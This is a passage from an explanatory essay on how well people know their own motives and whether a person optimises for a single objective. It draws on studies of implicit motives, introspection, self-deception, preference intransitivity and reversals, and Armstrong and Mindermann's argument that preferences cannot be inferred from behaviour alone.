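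Some evidence fits this well. Carol Constantian gave students pagers that went off at random moments. Students whose stories showed a strong need for affiliation were more often talking to somebody when paged, while those who said they valued company were more likely to say they would rather do things with others, such as visit a museum. In 1982 McClelland and Richard Boyatzis reported that stories written by new managers at AT&T helped predict their promotions over the next 16 years, though not for managers in technical jobs. In *Implicit and self-attributed motives to achieve* (2005), Brunstein and Maier gave students a task that required concentration. Students' implicit need for achievement predicted how well they did, and their self-attributed need predicted whether they chose to continue.

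Stories have only a modest advantage, though. In 1992, William Spangler combined the research on achievement and found that both stories and questionnaires predicted people's achievements only weakly on average. Stories did better when the task itself was rewarding, and questionnaires did better when the incentive came from other people.

If people knew their implicit motives, their questionnaire answers should resemble their story scores. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined the studies that had used both, and found almost no relationship:

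| Need | People | Correlation between stories and questionnaires | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 5,092 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Affiliation | 3,832 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Power | 2,282 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| All three combined | 5,884 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.13 means the two measures share less than 2% of their variation. The figure for power might be lower because people don't like to admit wanting it, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the three needs may not differ. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and the higher ones came mostly from older studies. By about 2000, the correlation estimated from the trend across studies was no longer distinguishable from zero.

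### Is the story test too unreliable?

Perhaps the stories are a bad measure. In 1972 the sociologist Doris Entwisle pointed out that a person's score on one picture does little to predict their score on the next. She put the reliability of such tests at only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect, which is too low for them to correlate strongly with anything.

Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for unreliability, but for the stories they used the agreement between coders, which averaged 0.86. This is generous, because two coders can agree completely about a story that the writer would never write again. The usual correction is:

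true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaires)

The observed correlation was 0.095, and the questionnaires' average reliability was about 0.75. If the reliability of the stories is only 0.3, the true correlation is 0.095 ÷ √(0.3 × 0.75), or 0.20, which means the two measures share only 4% of their variation. Unreliability therefore can't explain why the measures disagree, but it is a good reason not to tell someone what she wants on the basis of a few stories.

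Defenders of the test think critics have underestimated its reliability. Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, argue that researchers have calculated reliability incorrectly by treating the pictures as the test's items instead of the categories of imagery. John Atkinson, who helped develop the test, suggested that a motive may weaken for a while after someone expresses it, as hunger does after a meal. A person who writes a story full of ambition might then write a relaxed one, even though her overall ambition hasn't changed.

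More seriously, other indirect tests of the same three needs correlate weakly, or not at all, with the story test. McClelland and colleagues had argued that psychologists shouldn't give the same name to measures that don't correlate with each other. By that rule, it is too early to say that researchers have found a single implicit need for power.

The low correlations also don't show that people's questionnaire answers are false. Hubacher Haerle thinks his point about actions with several motives applies to McClelland's research too. A manager might take a promotion partly because she values responsibility, as she says on the questionnaire, and partly because she enjoys telling people what to do, as her stories suggest. She would be right about one motive and might have overlooked the other.

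### Money for yourself or the Red Cross

Researchers can also compare what people say they want with what they choose when they have to give something up. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson et al., 2023) reports five experiments that did this with 2,191 people. Some choices affected others, so participants might have wanted to look generous, while other choices had little to do with their self-image.

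An earlier study by the same group shows how such a comparison works. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, asked people to make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity such as the Red Cross, and another 52 between two kinds of gift card. They described the choices about charity with this formula:

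difference in value = s − α × c

In the expression s − αc, s is the amount for oneself, c is the amount for the charity, and α (alpha) is how much a person values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar for herself. Suppose a woman's α is 0.5. If she is offered $3 for herself or $4 for the charity, she takes the $3, because 3 − 0.5 × 4 is 1, which is positive. If she is offered $2 for herself or $5 for the charity, she chooses the charity, because 2 − 0.5 × 5 is −0.5, which is negative. The researchers estimated each person's α from her choices and compared it with her own report of how much she had wanted each reward.

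The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.90. They were high even among the 30 people who also gave a report before choosing, so those people can't have worked out what they wanted just by remembering their choices. But they may have tried to choose consistently with what they had already said.

The larger set of experiments also found strong correlations between reports and choices, and participants were more accurate about themselves than observers were. When the researchers changed how much participants cared about others, the participants' reports changed accordingly. But people whose motives didn't match their own standards tended to distort how much they had wanted to help. Reports can correlate perfectly with choices and still be biased, for example if everyone exaggerates their generosity by the same amount.

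These results are good evidence against the view that people are just guessing what they want. But they concern how much someone wants an outcome, not why. A woman could know exactly how much she wants the Red Cross to have her money and still be wrong about whether she wants this to help disaster victims or to feel like a good person.

### Do people hide their motives from themselves?

Some evolutionary theorists think people misunderstand their own motives because doing so benefits them. In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that selection could favour self-deception because people who believe their own lies don't show the nervousness that gives liars away. The psychologist Robert Kurzban compares the part of the mind that explains our behaviour to a press secretary, who may defend the president better if she doesn't know everything.

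Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply this idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In *Mysterious Motivation*, Hanson says that we misjudge our motives in ten large areas of life. For example, we think we choose medical treatment mainly to improve our health, but we use it more to show we care about others and to let them show they care about us. He thinks we rarely worry about such mismatches unless someone could accuse us of breaking a norm.

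The best evidence for Trivers's theory comes from experiments on confidence. In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported two experiments in which 688 people took a difficult test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. In private, these people rated their performance more highly than the other half did. The researchers also gave people feedback that was partly random, and those whose confidence it happened to raise became more persuasive.

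This supports both halves of the theory, because people deceived themselves when they had someone to persuade, and their greater confidence helped them persuade. But they were wrong about how well they had done on a test, not about what they wanted. It is a big step from that to claiming that a man who takes his mother to hospital is mistaken about his motive.

Suppose he pays for an expensive scan, and his relatives are impressed by his devotion. Their approval might be his hidden motive, or just a welcome side effect of trying to help his mother get better. As with Pam's rescue of Jim, it would help to know whether he would have paid if nobody could have found out.

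Simler and Hanson also argue that people who wanted medicine only for their health would take more interest in how well it works. But a frightened son may trust the doctor, or may not want to read about death rates. Some of the mismatches Hanson describes, such as falling for someone who lacks the qualities we say we want, may be ordinary mistakes about what we will like and needn't serve any purpose.

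People are also more willing to admit to unflattering motives than we might expect from the theory. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes a game in which players decide how much money to put into a shared fund. Afterwards, 54% of the 568 players surveyed said a selfish description fitted them best, and another 6% chose a competitive one. Hanson could fairly reply that admitting to selfishness in a laboratory game is much less risky than admitting it to your family.

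Sometimes people know they are being biased and approve of it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* that when people's moral values influenced their beliefs, they often recognised the influence and thought it was justified.

It is also uncertain whether selection favoured self-deception at all. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that our tendency to believe what suits us may be a side effect of other recent changes in the human mind that were useful overall. This explanation doesn't predict self-serving beliefs in particular rather than other mistakes. But if it is possible, we can't assume that a bias helped our ancestors just because it is widespread.

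### How do you know what you want?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that introspection is often thought to be more direct than perception. Some philosophers doubt that we can observe our desires directly, and they disagree about what we do instead.

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we interpret ourselves with the same ability we use to understand other people. A medical student may be aware of her daydreams, her inner speech and the sinking feeling she gets on Sunday evenings. Her mind infers from these and from her behaviour whether she wants to be a surgeon, so quickly that it feels like observing the desire directly.

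On Carruthers's view, someone who chose medicine can be wrong about her own motives much as she can be wrong about a friend's. She might mistake tiredness for a loss of interest, or accept a common theory about why people become doctors. But she usually has more evidence than her friends do, since they can't hear her inner speech or see her daydreams. The view can therefore explain both why people invent false reasons and why they often judge their own motives more accurately than observers do.

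Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), and Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), think we usually answer questions about our desires by considering the things we might want. If someone asks the student whether she wants to be a surgeon, she thinks about surgery. Byrne suggests that we follow roughly this rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

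The rule can fail when people don't want what they consider desirable. Someone who is depressed may see that dinner with friends would be good for her but not want to go. A student who admires surgery might conclude that she wants to be a surgeon, when she is only sure that it is a good thing to be. Byrne accepts that the rule has exceptions and thinks people can take other evidence into account.

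Moran is more interested in how people make up their minds than in how they detect their desires. He describes a person who accepts her therapist's evidence that she feels betrayed, although she can't see that anyone has betrayed her. She may have learned something true about herself, but she knows it only as an observer would. Moran thinks she would know it in the normal way only if she could come to feel betrayed in light of what had happened to her.

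Moran and Byrne's approach may help explain why questionnaires and stories disagree. A person asked whether she enjoys hard challenges could easily consider whether challenges are worth enjoying, and so report her values. Carruthers could explain the same answer by saying that her values influence how she interprets herself. The correlations don't settle which explanation is right.

Someone who wants to know her motives can use both methods. If the student is convinced that surgery is worthwhile but dreads every day in the operating theatre, the conflict should make her doubt her first answer.

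### Does it help to think harder?

Thinking about reasons can make people worse at choosing what they will like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), tested this with 43 female students:

1. Each student saw five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break".
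2. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans.
3. All of them rated the posters and then, in private, chose one to take home.
4. About three weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, how much they liked it, and so on.

Only 64% of the students who had analysed their reasons chose a painting, compared with 95% of the others. Those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied later, by about half a standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to say what was good about a funny cat than about a Monet. The reasons they gave temporarily changed what they liked, and their usual taste returned once they had the poster at home.

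The first part of this explanation fits the students' notes. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and the attitudes in their notes closely matched their later ratings. The second part is less certain. If students were unhappy because they had chosen the wrong poster, those who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as those who chose one without analysing their reasons. They were somewhat less satisfied, though the groups are too small to say why. Listing a painting's faults may have made them like it less.

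The effect was strongest among students who had taken few art courses, and it probably also depends on the kind of judgement. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

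Asking people better questions may reveal more about their motives than having them think for longer. In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, Small and Cook (2021) list five problems for sociologists who ask people why they did something. Interviewees may lie, forget, give reasons that sound sensible, describe something unplanned as intentional, or name one motive when they had several. Small and Cook borrow Alfred Schutz's example of someone who turns left on a garden path while deep in conversation. If you ask him why, he may give a motive for a turn he never decided to make.

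Guided introspection has had some success. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with switched photographs in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. People noticed 80% of the switches with this help, but missed most of them without it. Describing a choice may also have helped them remember the chosen face, so the result doesn't prove that they gained access to the causes of their choice. In 2022 Lauriane Lachaud and colleagues found that experienced meditators were more likely than other people to notice at least one switch. They didn't randomly assign people to meditate, though, so the meditators may already have been more observant.

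Neither experiment tested lasting motives. A small randomised trial by Ramona Roch and colleagues in 2017 came closer. Some of the 74 German students learned how well their goals fitted the motives in their picture stories, and some of these also did exercises to improve the fit. Six weeks later, the goals of the students who got this feedback matched their needs for achievement and power better than before, and the exercises made no clear difference. The students had improved the match by reading a report on their stories, so the trial is better evidence for outside feedback than for looking inward.

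### Knowing a motive without knowing its origin

Suppose a surgeon uses all these methods and correctly concludes that she wants respect above everything else. She still can't tell by introspection whether natural selection favoured that desire, because that depends on how the desire affected her ancestors, and she has no memory of their lives.

Her desire for approval can feel deep and automatic even if she learned it. Reading feels automatic too, and everyone has to learn it. She may have learned to enjoy approval when she was too young to remember it. If Carruthers is right, she has interpreted her feelings and behaviour correctly, and if Byrne is right, she has thought carefully about what is desirable. Either way, she would still need evidence from babies, other primates and people in very different societies to find out whether the desire evolved.

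## Is there one thing a person is optimising for?

Other people can observe the thousands of choices a surgeon makes, even if she can't tell by introspection what drives her. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed relying on such evidence, an approach now called revealed preference. If a shopper takes apples when she could have had pears for less, she reveals that she prefers apples. With enough choices, an economist could hope to find a single quantity, called utility, that she behaves as if she were maximising.

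This works only if her choices are consistent. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and cheese £2 a piece, and she spends £10 on two loaves and four pieces of cheese. The next week the prices have swapped, and she spends £10 on four loaves and two pieces of cheese. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Judging by her choices, she prefers the basket with more cheese in the first week and the one with more bread in the second. If her tastes haven't changed and she would always like a bit more food, no utility function fits both choices. Economists measure consistency with an index devised by Sydney Afriat, on which 1 is perfect. She scores 0.8 because the other basket cost a fifth less each time.

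*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large-scale experiment in which the consistency of people's choices varied markedly. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more household wealth. But consistency may not be a general trait. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports that people's consistency scores for risky choices in an experiment were unrelated to their scores for supermarket food purchases.

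Even a perfect score would show only that *some* utility function fits the person's choices. A widower who always buys what his wife used to buy might be perfectly consistent, but an economist who saw only his receipts would conclude that the purchases reflected his own tastes.

### Going round in a circle

A utility function also requires transitive preferences, which means that someone who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to make people violate this requirement, using five bets:

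| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each chance as a black slice of a disc, without the numbers. The slices for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so Tversky expected some students to ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize. The slices for a and e are clearly different, so he expected those students to choose the better chance there. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

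Tversky tried the bets on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed inclined to choose intransitively. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the bets in each pair 20 times. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky found significant intransitivity in five of the eight.

One student accurately described the rule he had used afterwards, but hadn't noticed that it led to intransitive choices. When Tversky asked whether it could, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

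Choices can also seem to go in a circle because what a person wants changes from day to day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who meets a student three days a week and always picks the nearer of two places. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and a coffee shop on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

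If someone is always transitive at the moment of choosing, these proportions must obey a rule for any three options:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For the professor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The student above breaks the rule with bets a, c and e, where the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, results like his could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then ran the experiment with 18 people they hadn't screened, and again only one violated the rule significantly.

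In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which 116 people chose between bets like Tversky's. They found strong support for an intransitive model in 35% of people by Tversky's standard, which would also count the professor as intransitive, and in 23% by the rule above. Both figures are rough, since the original researchers chose 13 of these people because they seemed prone to intransitivity, and never fully tested another 26.

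Intransitive choices are more common with some bets than others. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. The first pays more than the second five times out of nine, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery likelier to pay more will therefore make circular choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that circular choices could be the most common pattern.

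### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

People also contradict themselves when they express the same preference in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

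The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one, and few ever put a higher price on the safe bet after choosing the risky one.

No money was at stake, so the students may have been careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore had 14 students play for real money on a roulette wheel, after reminding them of their earlier answers and inviting them to think again. In 32% of cases, these students still chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the risky one. They did the opposite in 5%.

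Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, whereas a straight choice has no such starting point. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, found support for a difference between the two tasks. They estimated what each bet was worth to people by repeatedly offering them a choice between the bet and various sums of money. The reversals largely disappeared under this method, but the same people showed them strongly when they had to name a price. An economist who wants to know what a bet is worth to someone therefore has two answers and needs a further reason to prefer one.

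### Cake or salad?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who saw every choice a person made couldn't work out what that person wanted from behaviour alone, even if the choices were perfectly consistent. They were writing about AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them, but the argument applies equally to human observers.

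They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value he places on each thing he could do. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all his skills, weaknesses and biases. The observer sees only what the two produce together:

behaviour = p(R)

If the man always takes cake over salad, any of these explanations could be true:

| How he chooses (p) | Value of cake | Value of salad | What he takes |
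|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what he values most | 1 | −1 | Cake |
| Takes what he values least | −1 | 1 | Cake |
| Takes cake whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes what he values most, but a craving adds 0.5 to anything sweet | 0.2 | 0.6 | Cake |

In the first row he loves cake and gets what he wants. In the second he hates cake but always chooses what he likes least, so he eats it anyway. The two minus signs cancel out, because choosing the lowest value of −R is the same as choosing the highest value of R. In the third row he doesn't care, and in the last he would rather have the salad but gives in and eats the cake.

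Watching him for longer doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. If he takes the salad when the cake is stale, then on the first explanation he values stale cake less than salad, and on the second he values it more. Any set of values is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that connects them, even if it is one that ignores the values. But the choice of explanation matters a lot to anyone who wants to help him, since a friend who believed the second would take his cake away.

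### Doesn't the simplest explanation win?

The second explanation sounds ridiculous, and scientists normally deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that fully describes the planner and the values. They give two reasons why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour in terms of values and a planner has an opposite that is about equally simple. The opposite puts a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, which makes the program only very slightly longer.

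The other concerns explanations that are almost empty, such as the one in the third row. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The third row adds to that description only the claim that he values nothing, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones, because they have to specify how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an unrelated high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs also depend on describing people in a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like adding a minus sign are short, but this assumption is hard to object to.

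### What would break the tie?

People guess what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other, so they must be relying on more than behaviour and simplicity. They also use what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as acting sensibly.

Researchers often assume that people usually choose what they value more, apart from random slips. This rules out someone who always chooses the opposite of what he wants, but it leads them to misread people who repeatedly make the same mistake. Under this assumption, a smoker's thousandth cigarette would be overwhelming evidence that he wants to smoke, even if he would rather quit.

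Another approach starts with people whose goal seems obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions research that treated the rewards of professional tennis players as known and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances of winning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes using tasks with known rewards to learn how people turn rewards into behaviour. But what researchers learn about a player on court may not apply to her other choices, such as what to eat.

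*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of their limited capacity to think, so that many of their apparent mistakes are reasonable shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann had already discussed a version of this idea in which biases made sense in the environment where people evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Falling birth rates support that objection.

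Asking the man what he wants doesn't solve the problem. Telling someone that he loves cake is just another thing he does, and a man who always fails to get what he wants could also fail to say what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Even the accurate reports of what people cared about in a home don't solve the problem, because the researchers checked them against weights they had calculated by assuming that people choose what they value.

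Self-reports become useful once we assume that people usually know roughly what they want and try to get it. This modest assumption is enough to dismiss the second and third explanations. It is harder to choose between the first, that he wants the cake, and the fourth, that he wants to eat better but gives in. If he regrets it every evening and asks waiters to keep the trolley away, the fourth looks more likely. Studying his brain might show how the craving works, as experiments did for the rats that suddenly wanted salt. But someone would still have to decide whether the craving is part of what he wants or an obstacle to it.

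### One objective, or several?

People who ask what someone is optimising for may mean what selection favoured, what her reward signals reinforce or what she plans to achieve. Even if they agree to exclude selection, they can disagree about whether she has a single objective.

The simplest view is that a person has one hidden objective, which covers everything she cares about and how she trades one thing off against another. The best evidence for this view is that people's choices are often orderly. In an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, nearly everyone behaved as if they had a clear order of preference each time they chose, though the order could vary between choices.

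Conflict and relapse are much harder for this view to explain. A woman throws away her cigarettes on Sunday and buys another packet on Wednesday. A single set of rewards can produce this behaviour if rewards lose value quickly over the first few days of waiting and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and a simple version is:

value now = reward ÷ (1 + days to wait)

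Suppose a cigarette is worth 6 to her and a clear chest the day after is worth 10. A week in advance, the cigarette is worth 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the clear chest is worth 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11, so she plans not to smoke. When the cigarette is in front of her, it is worth 6 and the clear chest is worth only 5, so she smokes.

Her rewards haven't changed, but she is working against her own plans, so it is odd to say that she is optimising for one thing. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people discount like this, their behaviour alone doesn't reveal enough about their rewards for us to work out what would be best for them.

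Another explanation is that she has several control systems with separate objectives, and one led her to throw the cigarettes away while another led her to buy more. The best evidence for this view comes from cases in which such systems diverge. Addicts can crave a drug that gives them little pleasure, and people in a hurry often make an old response when they are trying to make a new one. Preference reversals could be a milder example, since Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and pricing evoke very different mental processes.

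The main difficulty is explaining how several systems produce one action. If a person's brain always gave health twice the weight of pleasure and picked the option with the highest total, she would behave exactly as if she had a single objective. The two views predict different behaviour only if the weights shift for reasons unrelated to what she will get, such as whether somebody asks her to choose between options or to name a price for each. The weights do seem to shift in this way. But a theorist who adds a new system for every inconsistency will explain no more than Harlow did by proposing a drive to manipulate things.

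### Is there anything underneath?

The psychologist Nick Chater argues in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* that people have no stable beliefs and desires inside them to discover, a view he also defended in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He disagrees with Freud that people repress their real motives, because he thinks there are none to repress. In his view, we improvise an answer when someone asks us why we did something.

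His best evidence comes from the people who fluently defended a face they hadn't chosen. Preference reversals also fit his view, because if people have no price in mind for a bet until a researcher asks for one, we should expect the way of asking to affect the answer. But the photographs show only that people improvise *reasons*. They had preferred one face to the other a few seconds earlier, perhaps because of a lasting taste that they described badly.

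The main difficulty for Chater is that people differ from one another in stable ways. Identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they exercise, and the stories that new managers wrote helped predict their promotions over 16 years. Even people who make intransitive choices are fairly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues found that when people's other choices suggested they would violate Tversky's standard, about two-thirds did, compared with about 15% of the remaining participants.

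Chater argues in his book that people improvise from precedent, much as a judge decides a new case in the light of old ones, so each person develops a characteristic style. This explains a good deal, such as why a woman who has supported Norwich City for 30 years cares whether they win: she has cared many times before. But if these precedents reliably lead her to buy a season ticket and sulk after a defeat, they have most of the effects we would expect a desire to have. Precedent also can't explain why a newborn baby is hungry.

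### Adopting a life goal

People might also start out with a jumble of motives and make them more unified. Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, thinks some people do this by adopting a life goal, which is something a person wants for its own sake, pursues in every part of their life, tries to find better ways of achieving, and protects from changes in their own motivation. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at the hospital without ever considering whether he could save more by giving money to charity. Gloor counts saving lives as part of this doctor's life plan, but not as a life goal.

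On this account, a life goal starts out like any other plan, as a way of meeting needs such as company or self-respect. It becomes a life goal when the person identifies with it more than with the needs it served. She doesn't have to be maximising anything. Gloor's example is Achilles, who wanted to be the bravest of warriors. If he had wanted to win as much fame as possible, he would have stopped to consider which battles were worth the risk, which the bravest of warriors wouldn't do.

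The best evidence for this view is that some people hold on to one aim through great hardship. Thomas Aquinas refused to leave the Dominicans even after his family had locked him up for about a year. But it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone has a life goal or just likes to think she has one. Gloor accepts that people can deceive themselves about this, and bases much of his account of how they choose their goals on introspection. It would help to see what a person does when she learns that her favourite way of pursuing the goal doesn't work. For example, if an animal rights campaigner loves marching but finds out that writing dull letters to supermarkets would spare far more hens, she has to choose between doing what she enjoys and sparing more hens.

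People who sincerely adopt a life goal still keep their other motives, and Gloor thinks even the most dedicated may give up if things get bad enough. A woman on hunger strike may have organised her whole life around her cause, but she still gets hungry and might be wise to ask her friends not to eat in front of her.
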